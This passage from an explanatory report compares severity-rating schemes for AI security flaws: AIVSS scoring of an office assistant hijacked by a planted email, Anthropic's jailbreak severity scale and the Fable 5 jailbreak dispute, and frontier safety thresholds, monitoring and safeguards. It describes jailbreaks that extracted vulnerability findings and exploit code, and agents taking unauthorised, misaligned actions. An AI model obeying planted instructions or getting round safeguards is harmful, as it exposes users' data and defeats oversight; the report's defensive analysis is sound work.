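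OWASP advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and never averaging scores, because the distance between two scores doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. But it considers a difference meaningful if it crosses a boundary between bands, as the difference between the office assistant's two ratings does.

One of OWASP's own examples shows how easily raters can diverge. An attacker gradually changes the goals of an online assistant by talking to it. OWASP sets user interaction to "active" because the attacker has to take part in the conversation, which results in a CVSS score of 2.1. However, FIRST defines this metric as the involvement of someone *other than* the attacker. If nobody else has to do anything, the CVSS score is 6.3, which moves it from the low band to medium. The AIVSS score rises from 7.1 to 8.6 but stays in the high band.

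The choice of formula makes an even bigger difference. With the stronger model, the same flaw in the same office assistant scores 6.5 under version 0.5 and 9.2 under version 0.8. OWASP describes the constant that version 0.8 uses for strong mitigation, 0.67, as provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work. Until someone compares AIVSS scores with the losses from real incidents, there is no way to tell which version is more accurate.

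Double counting is a smaller problem for this flaw. OWASP tells raters to consider everything the agent can reach through its tools when they judge the harm to other systems, and then to score the tools again as a factor. For the office assistant, the second count adds less than 0.1 points because the CVSS score is already high and leaves little room for an increase. The effect is larger for flaws with low scores. At a CVSS score of 2.1, the same half point for tools would add about 0.4. Mitigation can also count twice. If the operator requires approval for outgoing mail, a rater could lower both the autonomy factor and the mitigation factor because of it.

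Westcott raises the more practical objection that few organisations have the expertise to score the ten factors, and that agents change too quickly for the scores to stay current. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 555 stable releases between January and mid-July 2026. If only 3 in 100 of them changed the risk, a customer would have had to rescore a single flaw at least 15 times. Westcott works for Spektion, which sells a different approach based on monitoring software as it runs. The burden may also be smaller than this, since a release that only makes the model more skilled changes none of the factors, though someone still has to read the release notes to check.

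Supporters of AIVSS can reply that a common vocabulary is useful even if the final number is not. Without one, a vendor might call an agent "highly autonomous" and a customer might take that to mean it has many tools. With the ten factors written down, two raters who disagree can see whether they differ over the agent's memory, its logs or its freedom to act. The factors also help operators choose a remedy. OWASP notes that when most of a score comes from the agentic uplift, the operator should restrict the agent's autonomy or tools, because fixing the technical flaw alone will achieve little.

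That is a good reason to record the ten factor values, but not to add them up. For the office assistant, the most useful record would contain the CVSS string, each factor value with a reason for it, and the name of the model. It should also include the completion rate and the value of the stolen files from the operator's own tests, because none of the three schemes has a place for these figures and they are the most likely to change with the next model.

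## Scoring by what the attacker gains

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools. Anthropic drafted the scale with other companies after the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 over a jailbreak. At the time, there was no agreed way to judge how severe the jailbreak was.

### The Fable 5 dispute

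Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given the public capabilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for those partners.

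On June 12, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

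The government's order cited national security concerns, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department stepped in after Anthropic failed to close the jailbreak and take the model offline right away. This was the department's first use of these powers to restrict an AI model. Neither reported reason depends on whether attackers could have got the same help elsewhere.

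Anthropic's defence rested on that point. It first called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It then tested weaker models on the same material. Several of them found the same vulnerabilities, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

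This is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers little. But the comparison is fair only if the weaker models got no more help than Fable 5 did, because a model finds a vulnerability more easily when the tester points it to the right code. Reproducing the reported outputs also can't show what else the technique might have unlocked.

Several outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and had reviewed parts of the report, went further than the company. In a passage quoted by Willison, she argues that there was no bypass, because the researchers' requests were defensive and a model that refused them would be worse at fixing bugs. Signatories of an open letter reported by The Register urged the government to reverse the restrictions, which they said took the best tools away from defenders. The newsletter mtslive,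 in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, also doubted that the concerns about Fable 5 were justified. CNAS was more cautious, writing on June 26 that the exact severity "remains contested".

On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding.

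The models' return doesn't show who was right about severity. CyberScoop described the outcome as an agreement to deploy them with new safeguards against jailbreaks. The government may have accepted that the original finding was minor, or it may have considered the finding serious but the new classifier good enough.

### How the scale works

Anthropic outlined its rating criteria when it announced the return of Fable 5, and published a fuller draft in early July. It named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on it. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

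| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
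| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public |

Scores for capability gain run from 0 to 4, depending on whether the output helps experts in cyberattacks or only novices. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert could tell which three are real, the score is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one measure and low on the other.

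The rater adds the four scores and uses a table in the draft to convert the sum into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding scores on such a scale amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. Suppose the danger of a jailbreak is roughly

danger = gain × breadth × ease × discoverability

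Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(danger) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

If each score stands for the logarithm of one factor, the total stands for the logarithm of the danger. Anthropic calls its scale only "logarithmic in spirit", so this explains the design but doesn't give raters a formula.

It also shows why the scale needs a special rule for zero. If a jailbreak gives the attacker no gain, the product is zero, however famous and easy the technique is, but a plain sum would still give it points on the other axes. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is 0 and rates the finding CJS-0.

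Raters may raise the level that the sum produces but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible grounds for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other open findings. The first ground covers a technique that works only once but has a very dangerous result, and that would otherwise lose points for its lack of breadth.

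*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, the finding in the Amazon report gave zero or near-zero capability gain, so it would probably have been CJS-0 unless a rater saw a small gain in the speed or convenience of using Fable 5.

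Anthropic applies the same idea to what its safeguards block. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop it from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. If many models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find it too, because defenders can then fix it. This is probably the best argument for measuring gain, since a rating based on everything a model can do would treat ordinary bug-finding as dangerous and encourage developers to block it, even though that wouldn't hinder attackers.

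### Capability and the lead over public tools

Under this scheme, a more capable model doesn't automatically make a jailbreak more severe. What counts is its lead over the baseline, meaning the publicly available tools and models:

capability gain = capability of the jailbroken model − capability of the baseline, or zero if the baseline is ahead

These invented figures put both on a scale of 100 points:

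| | Jailbroken model | Baseline | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, original model | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| The next January, original model | 60 | 65 | 0 |
| The next January, newer model | 80 | 65 | 15 |

The jailbreak's rating on the same model falls to zero in seven months because public tools have improved. If the jailbreak also works on the developer's newer model, its rating rises instead. The rating depends on how capable the hijacked model is relative to public tools, so comparing the new model only with the old one is not enough.

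The first column should give the model's capability after the jailbreak, which Zhu and colleagues found can be almost as high as before.

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used Java software that was made public in December 2021. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, which would make the capability gain large. The rater could raise the severity level even if the jailbreak worked on nothing else, because finding a hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software is one of the grounds for raising it.

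Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it identifies Log4Shell. The flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the baseline has changed.

The rule against lowering a score doesn't allow a rater to calculate CJS-3 and then mark it down to CJS-2 on a hunch, but a new calculation at a later date can give any level, including zero. A CJS rating therefore means little without its date and a list of the tools and models in the baseline.

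### When public tools catch up

Log4Shell is a favourable example for the scheme because, after 2021, attackers got better tools but defenders also got patches and scanners, so a model that can identify the flaw became less dangerous. When a downloadable model catches up with a jailbroken one, attackers may have better tools without any improvement in defences.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that lag holds, downloadable models will match the closed models that were new in June 2026 by around the end of the year. Their users can also remove the safeguards, so they won't need a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief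 period in which defenders can use AI to fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available.

The following invented figures show what happens to a jailbreak's rating when the window closes.

| | Yearly harm if the developer fixes the jailbreak | Yearly harm if it stays open | Harm that the fix prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: no public tool matches the jailbroken model | $1 million | $11 million | $10 million |
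| The next January: a downloadable model matches it | $15 million | $15 million | $0 |

The rating falls to zero although total harm has risen, because attackers no longer need the jailbreak. The low rating is right for the developer, since a fix in January would prevent nothing. But it would badly mislead a hospital or bank that took CJS-0 to mean the attacks had become harmless. Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to the danger, and organisations defending themselves need to know the total danger.

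One reply is that a rater could publish both the level, with its date and baseline, and a separate description of the worst thing the jailbroken model helped with. When the baseline catches up, only the level would change. The June calculation remains useful as a record of how serious the jailbreak was at the time.

Raters also have to decide which models count as existing tools. Suppose attackers can jailbreak two companies' models to write the same malware, and no other tool can write it. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model in its baseline, both rate their own jailbreak at zero, and neither has much reason to fix it. Yet if both fixed their jailbreaks, attackers would lose the capability. A sensible baseline includes models that anyone can download and models that help when asked, but excludes help that attackers can get only through another fixable jailbreak. Anthropic's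 comparison in the Fable 5 case fits this baseline if the weaker models answered without a jailbreak.

Even with an agreed list of tools, measuring the baseline is hard. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model's performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. A tester who gives the jailbroken model an elaborate set of tools and the public model a single plain prompt will overstate the gain, and doing the reverse will understate it. In July, mtslive noted that the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz had flatly disagreed with the *Wall Street Journal*'s declaration that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity. Raters who disagreed about this could put the same jailbreak at opposite ends of the scale.

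Tests can also be too easy, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that this was happening with hacking benchmarks. If the jailbroken model and the public one both solve nearly every task, the measured gain is close to zero, but the jailbroken model may be far ahead on harder tasks outside the test. Before using the rule that stops the scoring at zero, a rater should check that the test was hard enough to show a difference.

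The problem of baselines is older than the CJS scale. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, was already discussing it in connection with the developers' safety policies. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the "baselining challenge" an open question and suggested that shared industry practices might help.

### Likelihood within a severity score

Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets from a jailbreak. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability concern likelihood, since they describe how quickly the jailbreak can become, in Anthropic's words, "a real-world problem". A technique that a researcher keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability and gets the full score if the researcher posts it online, although the harm from any one use stays the same.

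Mixing the two can reverse an order of severity. In this invented comparison, every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential jailbreak with expert-level output | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Public jailbreak that mainly helps novices | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| The confidential jailbreak after someone publishes it as a simple tool | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

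The public jailbreak starts with the higher sum, although the confidential one could do much more harm and would score higher if it leaked. A developer that worked strictly from the sums would fix the public jailbreak first and might still be working on it when the confidential one leaked.

By the usual definitions, then, the CJS level is a risk rating. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, analysing how often it will occur, and analysing its consequences. The CJS axes cover part of the frequency and part of the consequences, but leave out factors such as how many attackers want the capability and how well their targets can defend themselves.

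Anthropic could reply that developers need a measure of urgency more than a measure of harm alone. A jailbreak that thousands of people are already sharing is urgent even if each use does only moderate damage. Multiplication makes sense in a scale for this purpose, since expected loss is also likelihood times harm. If a confidential jailbreak is alarming enough, the rater can raise its level.

That reply justifies the total but not calling it "severity". Someone who uses the CJS level as the severity in a risk calculation and multiplies it by likelihood will count likelihood twice. Publishing the four scores next to the level, as a CVSS string does for its metrics, would prevent this, so readers could use the first two scores for severity and estimate likelihood themselves.

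The score of zero for confidential techniques deserves particular caution because it assumes that nobody else will find what the reporter found. That may be reasonable for a while if the reporter spent months on specialist work. But if the technique was easy to find, an attacker could discover it the next day, even if the reporter keeps it secret.

### Developers that grade themselves

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to want a low rating, and it chose the comparison models and ran the tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers generally have this conflict of interest. Developers like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. They usually grade reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and one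 developer might give top severity to a finding that hardly interests another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and says developers dispute its severity ratings despite those contacts.

The rule against lowering a CJS level stops a developer from marking down the result, but not from choosing low scores to begin with. The rule about zero makes this more serious, because a developer that rates capability gain at 0 needn't score the other axes. Capability gain is therefore the most powerful score in the scheme, and it is also the one most influenced by the developer's choice of baseline.

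However, outsiders can check a claim of zero gain more easily than many other claims. If a developer names the weaker models that produced the same output, anyone with access to the output and those models can repeat the test. In June, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, whose researchers had made the report, and neither was likely to accept a careless comparison. This check works less well when the output is too dangerous to share widely, as it will tend to be for the worst jailbreaks.

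Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to adopt similar ones. They propose that each developer publish criteria detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off on the decision and include it in published statistics, so a company that regularly graded too low would be easy to spot. Eventually, they want an independent organisation to grade all reports and pass them on to every developer affected. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers and Gleave's organisation does the kind of work an independent grader would need.

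Anthropic lets anyone submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with the company. This makes outside ratings possible, because a researcher who thinks Anthropic has rated a jailbreak too low can say so in public and show why. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons don't allow this.

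Independent tests of safeguards can also help by providing evidence of how easily a model can be weaponised. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. These estimates don't measure how much better the model's help would be than what the attacker could get from a public tool.

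Resilient Cyber suggests transferring ownership of the scheme from the companies whose models it rates to a body such as OWASP, which already maintains AIVSS. Otherwise, the newsletter warns, each developer and regulator might invent its own scale, and everyone else would have to translate between them.

In November, the scheme moved beyond a single developer. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft, but don't include the fourth, discoverability. If the Forum's score leaves it out altogether, posting a jailbreak online will no longer by itself raise its rating, which would bring the score closer to a measure of severity.

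The change in who backs the proposal is more certain. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A shared scale would make it harder for one of them to call a jailbreak minor when another had rated a similar one critical. But all six develop AI models, so they would still share an interest in low ratings, and somebody would still have to decide who applies the scale.

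### Why the method doesn't fit a hijacked assistant

Capability gain works as a measure of severity for jailbreaks because the attacker already has access to the model and wants better help from it. A stranger who hijacks the office assistant instead gains access to the employee's mailbox and files, which no public tool supplies, however good it becomes.

Suppose the planted email tells the assistant to send out one named file. Attaching a file to a message takes no special skill, so a rater who compared only skills would put the capability gain at 0, stop there, and rate the flaw CJS-0, even though the company had lost the file. If the rater also counted the stolen access as a gain, nearly every successful theft would score high on weak and strong models alike, so the axis would barely measure capability.

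Breadth is also a problem, because a technique that works on only one target scores low even though it may seriously harm that target. The attacker's inability to repeat it elsewhere is what lowers the score. The scale also covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic puts fraud and scams outside the scope of the classifiers it describes alongside the scale. A hijacked assistant might do its most expensive damage by persuading the finance department to change a supplier's bank details, yet a rater would have trouble placing that on any of the four axes.

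Resilient Cyber makes a related criticism of the scale, even when it is used for jailbreaks. The scale ignores what the model can reach and what it can do without approval, so the same technique gets the same score in a customer service chatbot and in a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems. According to the newsletter, organisations will probably have to add this context themselves, and it is unlikely that most will.

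Comparing the attacker's position with and without the exploit is still useful if the rater separates access from skill. To isolate the value of the assistant's skill, the rater can imagine an attacker who has the same access but uses the best public model to do the thinking. Anything the hijacked assistant achieves beyond what that attacker could is due to its own capability.

The size of that part depends on how much the assistant can send out before somebody stops it. In the earlier worked example, the loss was $50,000 with the weaker model and $200,000 with the stronger one, which chose better files. But if the assistant can send out all ten thousand files unnoticed, it doesn't need to pick out the valuable ones, because the attacker can sort through them later with a downloadable model.

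| | Loss with the weaker model | Loss with the stronger model | Difference due to the assistant's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can send out only a few files | $50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| The assistant can send out every file unnoticed | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

The second row assumes that both models can manage the bulk transfer. In that case, an operator shouldn't rate the flaw lower just because the assistant runs on a weak model. A limit on outgoing files would reduce the loss with the weaker model to $50,000, but it would help much less with the stronger one, which can do the same damage by sending only a few documents.

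When a better downloadable model appears, an attacker gains less capability from an existing jailbreak. But the harm from hijacking the office assistant may go up, because someone who has stolen ten thousand files can use the new model to find the valuable ones more easily.

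## How frontier safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability

The CJS scale rates a jailbreak after somebody has found it, but developers also have to decide before release how hard a model should be to misuse. Leading developers do this under a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties the required safeguards to what their models can do. Capability also affects how serious a bypass is under these policies, but in steps.

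### How a threshold works

A developer first tests what a model could do without its safeguards, for example whether it can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level at which the model could contribute substantially to severe harm. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must add safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it.

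Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a model that has reached no capability threshold as posing "an acceptable level of risk", because it shouldn't have the capabilities needed for severe harm. Jailbreaking such a model therefore exposes none of the capabilities the framework is meant to guard, but the same jailbreak of a model above a threshold can invalidate the developer's case for having released it.

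These invented figures compare a threshold of 60 with a score that rises continuously:

| Model's capability (out of 100) | A working bypass, judged by the threshold | A working bypass, scored continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Tolerable | 4.0 |
| 59 | Tolerable | 5.9 |
| 61 | Breach | 6.1 |
| 95 | Breach | 9.5 |

The threshold separates two nearly identical models and treats the models at 61 and 95 alike. The continuous score avoids both problems but doesn't set a point at which a developer should act. Developers need such a point because safeguards cost money and a model is either released or not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an example. On August 7, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the highest cyber threshold, and it extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to everything the model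 did with tools. Such monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used for the work it covers. A rise in the score from 8.6 to 8.9 would not have settled whether the monitoring was worth that much computing power.

Test errors can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose stronger safeguards apply from a score of 60, and a model's true capability is exactly 60, but its test results vary around that value with a standard deviation of 5. Half the time the model would score below 60 and not receive them. If the developer instead began a closer assessment at 50, it would miss this model only about 2% of the time, though it would also have to examine some harmless models. Google sets such "alert thresholds" below its main ones, mainly to allow for models that improve before the next assessment, but they also give some protection against test error.

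### Where the cyber thresholds lie

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

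OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. The thresholds may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

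A model reaches Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google measures this help against a world without generative AI. OpenAI similarly tracks a type of risk only if AI makes possible an outcome that older tools, such as those of 2021, did not. These baselines stay fixed, unlike the one in the CJS scale, so a model remains above a threshold even after public tools catch up with it. Google takes that into account later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

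The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The omission is surprising because Anthropic's Fable 5 had just been at the centre of a dispute over cyber capabilities. However, the threshold for automated research calls for an argument that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by any means, which would include a cyberattack. Anthropic also addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

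The law requires companies to have thresholds but mostly lets them choose where to set them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and all three companies have signed it. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, including cyber offence, and define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and check whether a model has reached them. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit both sets of rules and has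 tiers for the Code's four risks.

### How robust the safeguards must be

None of the three developers requires safeguards that nobody can ever get past, and no developer could promise that. Google DeepMind looks for evidence that attackers are "unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards". It can also consider how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted the misuse the safeguards are meant to prevent, and whether other public models offer the same capability with weaker safeguards. A model that has reached one of Google DeepMind's main thresholds also needs a safety case, a written argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

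Anthropic wants a strong case that safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". How reliably a bypass works and how long it lasts therefore matter when rating it. A jailbreak that works on most requests for weeks would contradict such a case, but one that works once in fifty tries or stops working the next day would not necessarily do so.

Anthropic also raises the standard as capability grows, by assuming a stronger attacker:

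| Threshold | Attackers the safeguards should withstand |
|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Well-funded and well-staffed groups |
| Automated research | Any users, including teams backed by leading states |

A jailbreak that takes a well-funded team three months to develop may be tolerable at the threshold in the top row but would be a failure at the other two. Severity therefore rises with capability in several steps rather than one, because at each threshold another class of bypass counts as a breach. But the table describes what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the standard in the top row but doesn't guarantee it, and says it can't commit to following all the recommendations on its own.

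OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring may stop requests that the model accepts, so the whole system may fail less than 8.5% of the time. But outsiders can't easily tell from the framework whether 91.5% is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, complains that its sections on safeguards don't specify the level of assurance they should provide.

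The EU Code requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, but does not define "sufficiently." SB 53 requires a developer to describe its safeguards and how it reviews whether they are adequate, without setting a minimum strength.

### When someone finds a bypass after release

If someone discovers a bypass after release, the developer's original safety case may no longer hold. Google DeepMind lists finding and patching jailbreaks among its possible safeguards. It may update its risk assessment in response to incidents, and it sends any material change to a safety case back to the internal body that reviews them.

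For Astra, OpenAI relies on a round-the-clock rapid-response programme, and it retests every jailbreak from earlier testing periods to check that the fixes still work. It is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. The capability threshold determines which models need the programme, which can then use severity scores to help decide which findings to handle first.

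Anthropic's current policy has no fixed procedure for responding to a new bypass. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report disclosing noteworthy changes in its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) also keeps online a non-binding plan from October 2024 to patch new jailbreaks quickly and retrain its classifiers on them. If a patch took too long, the company planned to change the model's prompting in the meantime.

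None of the three policies sets a deadline for closing a bypass or a rule for when to withdraw a model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June because of export controls, not its own policy.

Under the EU Code, a signatory must revisit its assessment if it has good reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. A reliable jailbreak of a model above a threshold would probably be such a reason. Signatories must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

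California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm does not count, however dangerous the model. If a researcher confidentially reports such a jailbreak, the developer could therefore have to redo its assessment for the EU without having to file an incident report in California.

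### Whether hijacking by a third party counts

The safeguards described so far are mostly designed for cases where the attacker is the model's user. The three policies address hijacking by a third party only indirectly, if at all.

OpenAI divides its safeguards against harmful behaviour into those against malicious users and those against a misaligned model. For Astra, it names two pathways to severe cyber harm, "Malicious actors using the model" and "The model taking unauthorized, misaligned actions". A hijacked agent fits neither pathway well, because its user means no harm and the model may be trying to follow instructions that it mistakes for the user's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it places this under browsing and workplace behaviour, apart from the protections that the Critical rating required.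 In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again grouped the protections for released models under misuse and misalignment.

Google DeepMind defines misuse more broadly, as the risk of "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models". This arguably covers someone who hijacks another person's agent. But several safeguards Google suggests, such as verifying users and moderating accounts, would apply to the victim rather than the attacker.

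Anthropic describes harm that people cause "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A stranger who hijacks a model by planting instructions in an email does neither. Anthropic comes closest to covering this case in its threshold for high-stakes settings, which applies to trusted systems that could commit sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". That direction could come from a hijacker. The threshold depends on the system's access to sensitive assets as well as its skill, so permissions count as part of the danger.

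SB 53 comes closer to covering hijacking because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, whoever gave the instruction. The harm would still have to reach the law's very high minimum.

This gap could matter for the most capable models. An attacker could plant instructions in a code library that make a security company's coding agent attack a power supplier. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and gives vetted defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities. The hijacker would benefit from the security company's good standing and might get more help than a jailbreaker with a new account. Controls that examine what the model is doing could still stop the attack. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring, for example, checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised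 behaviour, whatever caused it.

A reasonable test for rating such a flaw is whether the hijacked agent could do what the threshold's safeguards exist to prevent. If it could, the flaw has defeated those safeguards, even if the developer classifies it as prompt injection and handles it elsewhere. The office assistant's planted email would not meet this test, because stealing one company's files does far less harm than any of these thresholds addresses.

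### Turning capability into expected harm

Thresholds mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous, but they don't measure how much harm to expect. In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI tried to estimate that harm in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which presents nine risk models for different kinds of cyberattack.

Each risk model divides an attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. SaferAI then estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm each successful attack does. Some estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study, in which participants answer separately, see the group's responses, and revise their own. Others came from language models simulating experts. Both groups used scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench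 and BountyBench, to judge how much an AI model with a given score would help an attacker. SaferAI then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to show how uncertainty about each quantity affects the total risk.

At its core, such a model extends the expected-loss formula to a whole population of attackers:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

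Here it is with invented figures for ransomware attacks on small companies:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 32% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then extracting a payment | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
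| Yearly harm | $50 million | $144 million |

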